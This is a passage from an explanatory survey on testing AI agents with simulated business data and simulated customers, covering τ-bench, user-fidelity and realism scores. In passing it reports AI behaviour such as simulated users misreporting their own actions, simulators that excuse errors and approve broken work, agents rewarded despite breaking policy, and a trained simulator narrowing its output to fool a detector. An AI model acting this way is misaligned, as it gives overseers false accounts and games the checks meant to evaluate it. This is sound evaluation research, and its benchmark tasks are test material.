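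The system has 66 simulators, each of which imitates one business product and returns the part of the record that product would hold. For example, the simulator of Gong, which records sales calls, returns a transcript, while the Salesforce simulator returns the same call as an activity linked to the customer. The two agree because they draw on the same record. The text comes from templates, so it lacks much of the ambiguity and variety of human writing.

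The simulators are useful for continuous integration, in which developers run automated tests after every change to their code. Each simulator is available as a container image, a package that includes everything it needs to run offline. If the developers fix the seed, the date and the version, the simulated company stays the same from one run to the next. If the bicycle maker's connector returned 312 tickets yesterday and returns 310 after a change to its code, the developers know the data did not change, so they can look for the fault in the code.

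Developers must also be able to change the generator without altering unrelated data. If it drew all its random values from one sequence, adding a detail to each employee would shift every later value, including customer names and ticket dates. The generator therefore has 21 parts, each with its own random sequence.

Era by Eon can also generate databases to fit a list of questions. A language model designs the tables, and ordinary code fills them. The code adds rows that answer each question and near misses that fail one condition. For a question about failed jobs in Europe that nobody has deleted, a near miss might be a failed European job that someone deleted. Software that doesn't check for deletion will give a wrong answer. The program computes the expected answers from the finished tables and stores a rule for comparing each one, such as whether the order of a list matters or how much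 rounding to allow. It also checks that each question has only one right answer. A question about the ten largest contracts, for example, has more than one if the tenth and eleventh have the same value.

Gruenbaum and colleagues score realism with 28 statistical checks. Across 23 simulated companies, their improvements raised the average score from 60.3 to 99.1 out of 100. A separate detector flags records with obvious signs of generation, such as evenly spaced timestamps, and the share flagged fell from 55.2% to zero.

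These numbers are weak evidence of similarity to real companies. The generator and the scoring program use the same table of target statistics, so a wrong target would produce unrealistic data with a high score. Three of the 13 targets are estimates without a source. Only four of the 23 companies had enough records for the checks on how unevenly activity is spread across customers. The team also had no large collection of real company records to calibrate the detector on, and states that the service cannot replace a final rehearsal with real data. These limits matter less for connector tests, because a connector that skips the second page of results will do so whether or not the tickets sound natural.

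### Testing assistants that take action

The hosted version of Era by Eon is read-only, so it cannot test whether an assistant makes the right changes. EmailBench tests this with 206 tasks in a simulated mailbox of 65 messages, along with a calendar, contacts and a to-do list. One task is to create a set of project folders and move the matching messages into them. Programs check specific results, such as whether a folder exists, and a judge model grades the less mechanical requirements.

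Singh and colleagues tested eight model configurations, all older than today's best models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing 33.5% of the tasks. 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an error, but a call that runs without an error can still take the wrong action, like moving the wrong message.

Some of the failures may come from the test itself. After an agent moves a message, the mailbox can still appear unchanged when the agent reads it again. For 54 tasks, the agents also lacked a necessary tool or had the wrong person's mailbox. Yet Sonnet passed 48.1% of these tasks and only 28.3% of the others. The two groups differ in other ways, but the result raises doubts about the grading, especially since the judge model alone graded 42.6% of the 54 tasks, compared with 13.2% of the others.

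### Writing harder questions

A test that every system passes cannot help a company choose between them. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by generating questions from a company's existing documents. A model drafts a question and copies the passages that support the answer, and a program checks that each quotation appears word for word in its source. CoverSynth spreads the questions across documents, types of user and types of question.

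CoverSynth also turns answerable questions into unanswerable ones. For example, it might remove the number from a question about order 1182, leaving "When will the order arrive?" If several orders are open, the assistant should ask which one the user means. One model confirms that the question has the intended defect, and another tries to answer it. CoverSynth keeps the question only if the second model fails.

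Sharma and colleagues tried this on RepLiQA, a collection of fictional documents with questions written by people. For 91% of the human questions, every search system they tested found all the required documents, compared with only 12% of the generated questions. Much of this difference is probably by design, because 72 of the 100 answerable generated questions require more than one document, while the human questions require only one. The generated questions separate strong systems from weak ones better, but they are not necessarily more like the questions employees ask.

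### What a pass shows about real documents

The best evidence on this comes from a study that used real documents and varied only the questions. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested the search component of a chatbot at the Warsaw University of Technology. They generated 1,851 questions from the university's documents and collected 322 from students in a survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions, some of which were as short as "Timetable?"

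The three search configurations placed the right page among the top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions. The student figures cover only the 165 questions that a page in the collection could answer. The other 157 were too vague, or required personal information or live data, so the chatbot would have to decline, ask for details or refer the student to a person. The generated set contained no such questions.

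Combining keyword and vector search worked best on the generated questions, scoring 89.6%. On the students' questions, the combination scored 52.7%, while vector search alone in the same database scored 54.5% and took less time. The difference is only three questions, so it does not show that vector search is better, but adding keyword search no longer had a visible benefit. Students may have written shorter questions in a survey than they would in a real chat, which could exaggerate the effect.

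Synthetic questions can still be useful for tuning a single method. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared settings such as the number of passages a system retrieves. These settings ranked in a fairly similar order on human and synthetic questions, although systems scored higher on the synthetic ones. The rankings generally agreed less when the paper compared the models that write the answers.

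Software that passes a test on simulated documents can therefore read the formats and find clearly stated facts when the questions are also clear, but the test does not show how often it will succeed with real employees. A small lead over another system may disappear in real use. A failure is often more informative. If the answer key is correct and the assistant reports the old delivery date despite having the new one in its files, it will probably make the same mistake with real orders. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from the intended users before choosing a search method. The bicycle maker could start by asking its buyers what they last typed into the search box.

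## Testing chat agents with simulated users, and whether those users follow their role

A list of questions and answers cannot fully test a customer-service agent, because customers rarely give every detail in their first message and what they write next depends on the agent's reply. Testers therefore have a second language model play the customer. This *simulated user* can respond to anything the agent writes, and testers can repeat a task many times without recruiting anyone. But the simulated user also makes mistakes, which testers will miss if they score only the agent.

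### The τ-bench test loop

*τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It includes a fictional shop and a fictional airline, each with a database of 500 customers, a written policy for the agent, and tools for reading and changing the database.

1. The simulated user receives a private task description that the agent never sees. In one shop task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants the one that saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts.
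2. The simulated user writes a request. At each turn, the agent either replies or calls a tool. The simulated user sees the replies but not the tool calls.
3. The tool calls read or change the database. The tools block some forbidden actions, such as a refund to a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to follow other rules from the policy.
4. When the task seems complete, the simulated user writes a marker that ends the conversation.
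5. A program compares the final database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for required facts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the only correct change for Mei is the return of the water bottle. The agent's messages must also contain the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

The reward is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. This scoring is fast and objective, but it works only if the task description allows a single correct outcome. If Mei had no stated preference, she might choose the return in one run and the exchange in the next. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trials and reworded each description until they found no ambiguity. An agent can also earn a reward of 1 while breaking the policy, for example by processing the return without asking Mei to confirm, because the database is still correct.

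A company needs an agent that succeeds every time, so Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the probability that an agent solves a task in all of k runs. If it succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to pick k successful runs divided by the number of ways to pick any k runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An agent that succeeded in six of eight runs has a pass^1 of 75%, but its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. GPT-4o, the best agent in 2024, solved 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

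### A simulated user with a phone

In technical support, the customer has to do part of the work, so *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated user tools to operate a simulated mobile phone. In one task, a program switches the phone to airplane mode and dislodges its SIM card. The simulated user, John Smith, knows only that the phone shows "No Service".

The agent finds his account and asks him to check the phone's status. The simulated user uses a tool to check it and reports that airplane mode is on. He switches it off at the agent's request, but there is still no signal. The agent then has him check the SIM card and put it back in properly, and the signal returns. At the end, a program checks whether the phone is connected.

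The phone makes the simulated user more reliable, because the model can read the status instead of making it up. Human reviewers found simulated-user errors in 16% of the telecom conversations, 40% of the shop conversations and 47% of the airline conversations. Errors that prevented the agent from succeeding occurred in 6%, 12% and 13%, respectively. The samples were small, and the 6% is only three conversations.

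Having to guide a customer also makes the task harder for the agent. When Barres and colleagues let GPT-4.1 operate the phone itself, its success rate was 18 percentage points higher.

The current version, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, adds noisy voice calls and a bank whose agent must search 698 documents. It also corrects wrong answers and ambiguous tasks in the older sets. *J-tau*, a Japanese version by Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were still invalid. Some didn't specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent had to guess.

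### Functional fidelity and behavioural realism

*Functional fidelity* is how well a simulated user follows its assigned role and rules, and *behavioural realism* is how closely it resembles real people. Suppose the supplier of the brake sets tests its chat agent with a simulated Marta, who is supposed to give her order number only when the agent asks for it. If she gives it in her first message, she breaks the rule, although many real buyers would do the same. If she patiently answers the same question five times, she may be following every rule, but few real buyers would be that patient.

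Measuring a simulated user's realism requires data from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) collected this data by having people take the simulated user's place. Judging functional fidelity requires only the role description and the conversation.

### The User Fidelity Score

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured functional fidelity on τ-bench tasks. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote criteria based on the private description and the general rules for simulated users. Each criterion had to quote the text it came from. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria, and Opus then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the user.

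The criteria cover four kinds of failure: making up facts, giving information too early, straying from the goal, and withholding information or skipping an action that the agent requested. The *User Fidelity Score* (UFS) is the share of episodes, or complete conversations, in which the simulated user meets every criterion that applies:

UFS = episodes with no failed criterion / all episodes

UFS is a strict measure because failing any one criterion fails the whole episode, whether the slip is trivial or ruins the test. The tasks have 5.7 criteria on average. If a simulated user passes each one independently 95% of the time, it passes them all in only about 75% of episodes (0.95^5.7 ≈ 0.75). A UFS of 0.90 would require a pass rate of about 98% per criterion.

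Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the simulated user. Seven models each played the user in 375 tasks from the shop, airline, telecom and banking sets.

| Simulated user | Agent's mean reward | UFS | Cost per conversation (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 | 2.5 |
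| Gemma 31B | 0.737 | 0.845 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 26B | 0.720 | 0.759 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.644 | 0.599 | 1.4 |

The same agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, depending on the simulated user. Each simulated user attempted each task only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but a gap of 15 points over 375 tasks probably isn't. Two companies that test their agents with different simulated users cannot safely compare the results.

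A high reward also doesn't show that the simulated user was faithful to its role. Qwen3.6-35B produced the third-highest reward but had the second-lowest UFS. Across all seven models, the simulated user committed at least one violation in 24.4% of the episodes in which the agent succeeded.

### Premature disclosure

The most common violation was *premature disclosure*, in which the simulated user gives information before the agent asks for it. The rules explicitly forbid this. In one telecom episode, the simulated user opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002."

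The reward hardly reflects premature disclosure because it depends mainly on the final state. The agent needs the phone number to find the account, and the account ends up the same whether the agent asked for the number or the simulated user volunteered it. On average, the agent's success rate was only about 4 percentage points lower in episodes with premature disclosure, compared with about 52 points lower when the simulated user strayed from its goal.

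Among successful episodes, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the simulated user disclosed too much too early. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since Jain and Sandhu did not control when disclosure happened, but they found the difference with all seven models. An agent that is poor at asking for information could pass a test meant to check that skill. In reinforcement learning, it would also earn full reward without practising the skill.

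Simulated users also misreported their own actions. In another telecom episode, Gemma 26B wrote that it was turning off airplane mode, but it never called the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. The agent still received full reward. An agent that relies on such a message may search needlessly for a different fault.

One weakness of the UFS is that the same model wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, and only one person checked a sample of its work. The UFS can also miss serious failures. The telecom tool logs, which can be checked without a judge model, show that the simulated user failed to make a required change to the phone in 54 of 658 episodes, yet it passed every criterion in 23 of those 54. Jain and Sandhu also tested only one agent, which may have been better than others at coping with a faulty simulated user.

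### How often errors affect the result

Other researchers report far fewer errors. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which introduced the banking tasks, two annotators found errors that could prevent success in 4 of 194 conversations. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that use everyday apps, reports that 4 of 312 replies (1.3%) from its simulated user were wrong.

These figures are compatible with a much lower UFS because they measure different things. The banking figure excludes errors that don't affect the task, including most premature disclosure. The AppWorld-UL figure is a share of replies, not conversations. If 1.3% of replies are wrong and errors are independent, about one in eight ten-reply conversations will contain at least one error.

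Even rare errors by the simulated user can matter when the agent is good, because there are few other failures. Yano and colleagues ran 342 trials of the Japanese shop tasks with GLM-5.2 as both the agent and the simulated user. Of the 63 failures, a judge model attributed 36 to the simulated user, 23 to the agent and 4 to the test itself. Most of those 36 happened because the simulated user ended the conversation too early.

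When the researchers gave the simulated user its general rules in English instead of Japanese, its failures fell from 36 to 12 and the number of successful trials rose from 279 to 305, although the agent had not changed. A simulated user's errors can also help the agent, so *SEATauBench* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian languages, separates serious errors that helped the agent from those that hindered it.

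### The assistant's wording in multi-step tasks

A simulated user has more chances to lose track of which step it is on when its task description is long. Teja, Talur and colleagues tested this in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) with 500 travel-booking workflows of 11 to 38 steps. A simulated user might have to book a hotel, then a train, or a taxi if every listed train is unavailable, and then a restaurant table at a time that depends on when the user arrives.

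A script determines which bookings succeed, and the assistant makes very few mistakes, so almost every deviation comes from the simulated user. The simulated user completes a workflow only if it makes every request in the right order and with the right details.

The researchers kept the same simulated user, Qwen3 235B, and varied how the assistant phrased its replies. They also tried ReUST, a prompting method in which the simulated user keeps notes on its progress.

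| Assistant's reply | Workflows completed | With ReUST |
|---|---|---|
| Names the task and whether it succeeded | 62.8% | 96.0% |
| Only success or failure | 72.6% | 93.2% |
| Lists every option tried so far | 82.0% | 90.6% |
| Restates the attempt and suggests alternatives after a failure | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| Restates the attempt | 92.8% | 94.2% |

The same simulated user completed either 62.8% or 92.8% of the workflows, depending on how the assistant worded its replies. Teja and colleagues explain that a reply restating the attempt serves as an external memory. In one workflow, the simulated user had five car models to try when booking a taxi. With the least helpful replies, it stopped after three and moved on to the restaurant. When the assistant repeated each model's name, the simulated user reached the fourth, which was available.

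A wordier agent could therefore score higher simply because its replies keep the simulated user on track. Some of that advantage may carry over to real customers, who also lose track, but the score does not measure how much.

With ReUST, the simulated user records the current task, the options it has tried, their results and the next action before it writes each message. This reduced the standard deviation between reply styles from 12.4 to 2.0 percentage points. A version whose notes listed which options had been tried, but not whether the last attempt had worked, completed only 35.0% of workflows with the success-or-failure replies. In about half of the runs, the simulated user booked a taxi and then kept asking for the remaining car models.

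Repeating the full task description at every turn also lowered completion, from 72.6% to 64.2%. With ReUST, the completion rate of Qwen3 32B, the smallest model in the study, fell from 25.2% to 16.8%. The study covers only travel bookings and leaves out the strongest commercial models, which might need less help.

### Simulated users in usability tests

Simulated users can also test an interface by clicking through it. *Grounding Persona-Driven Usability Simulation in Established Standards* (Touir, Ktata and Soui, 2026) describes a system that gives a model a persona, a goal and a working prototype. At each step, the model receives the page's appearance and structure and chooses whether to click, scroll or type. The system records the model's actions and errors, along with a running commentary.

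If the simulated user cannot find the checkout button, the button may be badly placed, or the model may have overlooked a button that most people would see. The model may also report a problem with a menu that does not exist, or stop following its persona. For example, one persona, David, is colour-blind and has to filter products by colour. If the model playing him can easily tell unlabelled colour swatches apart, it will miss a real defect.

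Touir and colleagues added a supervisor model that compares each complaint with the recorded actions to check whether the element existed at that step, whether the behaviour fits the persona, and whether the actions make sense for the goal. The system can then apply a fix and run the same persona again. One persona, David, failed to filter the products at first but succeeded after the system added text labels to the swatches.

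The researchers tested the system on 45 prototypes that usability experts had also inspected. They measured precision, the share of reported problems that matched the experts' findings, and recall, the share of the experts' findings that the system reported. On problems covered by an international usability standard, the system's precision was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for a single model without a supervisor. Its recall was slightly lower than the single model's, at 0.85 compared with 0.88. Its simulated users contradicted their personas at a rate of 0.8%, compared with 45% for the single model.

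The simpler system also lacked the repeat runs and the step that groups similar complaints, so the supervisor's checks may not account for the whole improvement. A successful repeat run also doesn't prove that the fix worked, because if the problem never existed, the complaint might disappear the second time whatever the fix was. Running the persona again on the unchanged page would help rule this out.

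Simulated users can also miss real defects by being too capable. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025), a model completed more tasks in mobile apps than people did and reported fewer navigation problems. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) warns that when a task's wording resembles a label on the page, a model predicts the designer's intended click better than it predicts users' actual clicks. The designer may then wrongly conclude the page is clear.

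Models that inspect an interface without playing a user have similar strengths and faults. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), GPT-4 found 73% and 77% of the usability problems in two apps, while five experts together found 57% and 63%. But in *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025), 24.3% of the problems GPT-4o reported were false alarms, some about things that were not in the screenshot.

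*UXBench* (2026) evaluates such reports by having a repair agent change the interface according to each report and a scorer measure whether the interface has improved. Fixing imagined defects should bring no improvement, so a report full of them would score poorly even if it sounded plausible.

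## How closely simulated users resemble real people

Behavioural realism has three levels. *Wording* is how the messages read, including their length, politeness and punctuation. *Conduct* is how the user behaves over the whole conversation, including when they give information, complain or stop. *Difficulty* is how hard the user makes the task for the agent being tested, which testers measure by the agent's success rate.

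A simulated user can write like a real person without behaving like one. Suppose a simulated Marta opens the brake supplier's chat with "where are my brakes", which is realistic wording. Her behavior is still unrealistic if she gives the order number, part number and due date in her next message, then cheerfully waits while the agent looks up the wrong order. A realistic success rate on its own is also weak evidence that simulated users resemble real ones. A simulated user might make the task easier by volunteering details and harder by forgetting one of its requests, and the two errors could cancel out.

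### People in the simulated user's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared how 451 people in the United States and 31 models played the customer in τ-bench's 165 shop and airline tasks. Three groups of people each covered all the tasks, which gave 495 human conversations. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, and succeeded in 77.8% of conversations with the easiest one. The human figure has a margin of error of about four points, so chance cannot explain the 14-point gap.

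One pair of conversations shows where the extra success may come from. A participant playing Daiki Johnson, a customer who wants to return an air purifier, answered a request for his name and postcode with "Daiki Johnson 80273". The participant gave other details only when asked, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method, thanked the agent and finished in three turns.

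The researchers measured such differences along four dimensions:

- *Communication style* covers features such as length and politeness. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Polite words appeared in 15.3% of human messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's.
- *Information pattern* covers how much users say, how early they say it, and how many order numbers and similar details they include.
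- *Clarification* covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty. GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate.
- *Error reaction* covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan. GPT-4o changed its plan in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people, who were more likely to complain.

Programs counted most of these behaviours by matching words and phrases, so the counts are rough. The error-reaction counts also cover every message, including those that did not follow an agent error.

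### The User-Sim Index

The *User-Sim Index* (USI) combines these four dimensions with two other measures into a score from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, the researchers compare the simulated value M with the human value H using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

If a behaviour occurs in 20% of human messages and 40% of simulated ones, the score is 100 × 2 × 20 / 60, or 66.7. The score depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a behaviour that occurs in 1% of human messages and 2% of simulated ones also scores 66.7. A mismatch in a rare behaviour can therefore lower the score as much as a mismatch in a common one. The formula also compares only averages. A simulated population in which everyone is polite in one message out of five would match a real population in which a fifth of customers are always polite and the rest never are.

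The fifth part of the index, *expected calibration error* (ECE), measures difficulty. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human users at each level, and average the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks:

ECE = Σ (share of tasks at the level) × |simulated success rate − human success rate|

Suppose 60 of 100 tasks are easy and 40 are hard. The agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks with simulated users and 80% with people, but on 30% of the hard tasks with simulated users and 50% with people. The overall rates, 66% and 68%, are almost the same, but the mismatch within each group gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14.

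The sixth part compares ratings. People filled in a survey about the agent after each conversation, and the models rated the same conversations. The ratings score is 100 minus the average difference as a percentage of the scale. The index is the plain average of all six parts:

USI = (style + information + clarification + reaction + 100 × (1 − ECE) + ratings) / 6

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | ECE | USI |
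|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
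| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 73.4 | 0.139 | 59.2 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

The human score comes from comparing the three groups of people with each other, and it is below 100 because people differ too. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, almost 17 points below the human score, despite matching people's style poorly. Stronger models were not reliably more realistic. Newer GPT models tended to score higher than older ones, but Claude Opus 4 scored lower than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 66.0. All 31 models are now at least a generation old.

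The human baseline also has weaknesses. The participants were playing a part and had no real air purifier to return. The researchers kept only the conversations that a GPT-5 judge passed, and in a check of 51 conversations, the judge rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. This screening may have removed some of the hasty or careless behaviour that real customers show, in which case the true gap between simulated and real users is wider.

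Models also rated the agent too highly compared with people. GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's for the agent's resemblance to a human, on a three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again, on a five-point scale.

τ-bench's automatic reward did not match people's opinions either. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that received no reward. Some of these customers may have been wrong, because a customer cannot see the database and may leave happy while the refund goes to the wrong card. The reward and the survey measure different things, and a company needs to know both.

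### Which people simulated users resemble

An average over many people can hide large differences between groups. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, usually about 40 per group. Each participant did four of 18 τ-bench retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. In the United States, they compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups.

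The first test measured how much the choice of simulated user affects an agent's success rate. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking fell in between. Results varied by about three points from run to run with either Claude model, so the true difference could be somewhat smaller than nine points.

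The researchers then compared people with a simulated user played by GPT-4o. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34, with ECE as a percentage:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| US, African American English | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |

The simulated user was the worst stand-in for speakers of African American English and for Indian participants. Across all ages in the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American English. This difference remained statistically significant after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The difference was largest among people over 55, with success rates of 52.1% and 33.4% respectively,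 although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. The differences in success between countries could be due to chance.

A brake supplier that tested its agent only with simulated users would see a single success rate for all buyers and have no warning that the agent served some of them much worse than others.

The size of the calibration errors is less certain than the differences between groups. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, then compared those same success rates with the rates for real people. If an agent normally succeeds on a task one time in five, it will still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The task then has a simulated success rate of zero, and a new set of runs would probably give a higher rate, whether the users were real or simulated. This may partly explain why US participants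 succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of zero. The same sorting applied to every group, so it cannot easily explain why the fit was worse for some of them.

Simulated and human users took a similar number of turns and wrote messages of similar length. But the simulated users were polite in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often.

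Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people to find out who had caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. With people, the most common cause was the user, at 62.2%, often because they had misunderstood something or only partly followed an instruction. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's own mistakes and might neglect how it handles confused customers.

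### Why helpful assistants make poor customers

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it a poor simulated user, because real users save effort and leave things out.

In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it does not know and asks the user for the answer. A person who needed help would not have the answer, but GPT-4o, playing the user, gave one in about 61% of cases, reverting to the role of assistant. Assistant models prompted to play users also rarely ended a conversation at the point where the real user had.

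More detailed instructions did not make simulated users more realistic overall in the User-Sim Index (USI) study. Researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. Across 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, above the human rate of 6%, and displays of emotion did not increase. The USI score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

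Individual instructions also had mixed effects in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026). On shop tasks, instructing the simulated user to write in fragments raised its USI from 72.0 to 79.6, while instructing it to be emotional lowered the score to 66.6, compared with a human score of 92.5. Seshadri and colleagues found that limiting politeness improved the fit for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American English, but worsened it for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English.

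One way to simulate users is to fine-tune a model on what real users wrote. Naous and colleagues used 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT to train a model, UserLM-8B, to predict the user's next message from a summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far. UserLM-8B kept to the user's role in 94% of multiple-choice tests. An AI-text detector gave its messages an average score of 80% for being human-written, compared with 90% for real users and 3% for GPT-4o.

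The best evidence for the researchers' explanation comes from applying the same training to two kinds of model. The one that had already been trained as an assistant predicted real users' messages less well than the one that had learned only to continue text, so assistant training seems to leave behaviors that are hard to remove.

Naous and colleagues also claim that better assistants make worse simulated users. They have less evidence for this, because they compared only a few larger models with their smaller versions. The comparison of 31 models found no such rule.

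UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below many ordinary assistants. HumanLM-opinion, another model trained to simulate people, scored 46.9. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent, and its messages contained an average of 4.8 order numbers and similar details, compared with 2.6 for people. It was trained on chatbot conversations with loosely stated goals, whereas a τ-bench customer must keep track of exact items, conditions and fallback wishes. The researchers who tested it blame its limited ability to follow such complex instructions, so its poor score reflects weak functional fidelity as well as unrealistic habits.

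A more difficult simulated user is not necessarily more realistic. In Naous and colleagues' coding and maths tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6 as the assistant when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4 when UserLM-8B did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but UserLM-8B often added demands that were not in the task, and no people did the same tasks for comparison.

Later models combine imitation with training to stay on task. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, used reinforcement learning to train UserLM-2.0. Part of the reward depends on how much of its goal the simulated user conveys, and part comes from a detector trained to distinguish its messages from those of real users. With a fixed detector, the model soon settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that passed as human, so the researchers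 retrained the detector every 25 steps.

Gul and colleagues count a conversation as valid if the simulated user conveys at least 80% of its goal, ends the conversation itself, avoids basic faults such as copying its instructions, and is judged human by at least one of three detectors. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulated user, 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 80.2% for real people. People revealed 56% of their goal in their first message, while two assistants prompted to act as users revealed between 70% and 77%.

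Fooling one detector in three is a lenient standard. The detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's messages gave them an average probability of 9.4% of being real, compared with 96.4% for messages from people. Gul and colleagues tested only chatbot conversations, so UserLM-2.0 has no score for customer service. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that their small fine-tuned model outscored Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 on the User-Sim Index. The early fine-tuned models' results therefore did not refute the explanation, because those models had lost much of the assistant's ability to follow a role along with some of its habits.

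### Faults that realism scores miss

A high score is useful only if it would fall when the simulated user did something badly wrong. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They took real sessions in which people worked with an agent on products such as web apps, games and designs, and had a simulated user replay each session twice, once normally and once with one of ten deliberate faults, such as pursuing a different goal, stopping early or approving broken work.

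One study tested whether three existing evaluation suites (sets of measures for judging simulated users) could detect ten faults. Each suite scored a version of the simulated user with the fault and a version without it. A suite detected a fault if at least one of its measures gave the faulty version a reliably lower score. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six faults, and VISTA detected five.

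All three missed a simulated user that favoured one agent by excusing its errors and praising imperfect work. This fault is especially harmful because it can change which agent wins the comparison. It is also hard to see in a single conversation, since some real customers are forgiving. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index did little better. When every conversation with the favoured agents was biased, it ranked an unbiased set of conversations above a biased one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The suites' combined scores were even higher for simulated users that approved broken work.

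Simulated users were also lenient when no fault had been added. In one session, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered both image files, while another delivered only text prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Zhou and colleagues propose their own suite, which measures whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, behave like real users on average, and individually keep the goal, requirements and manner of the person they represent. It detected all ten faults, but the same team designed both the faults and the suite, and some of its measures are weak. Its population measures could not detect early stopping, because the normal simulated user talked for longer than real people and cutting it short made it look more realistic. Its best measure for single conversations could barely separate normal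 replays from faulty ones. A threshold strict enough to block 95% of the faulty replays would also discard 90% of the normal ones.

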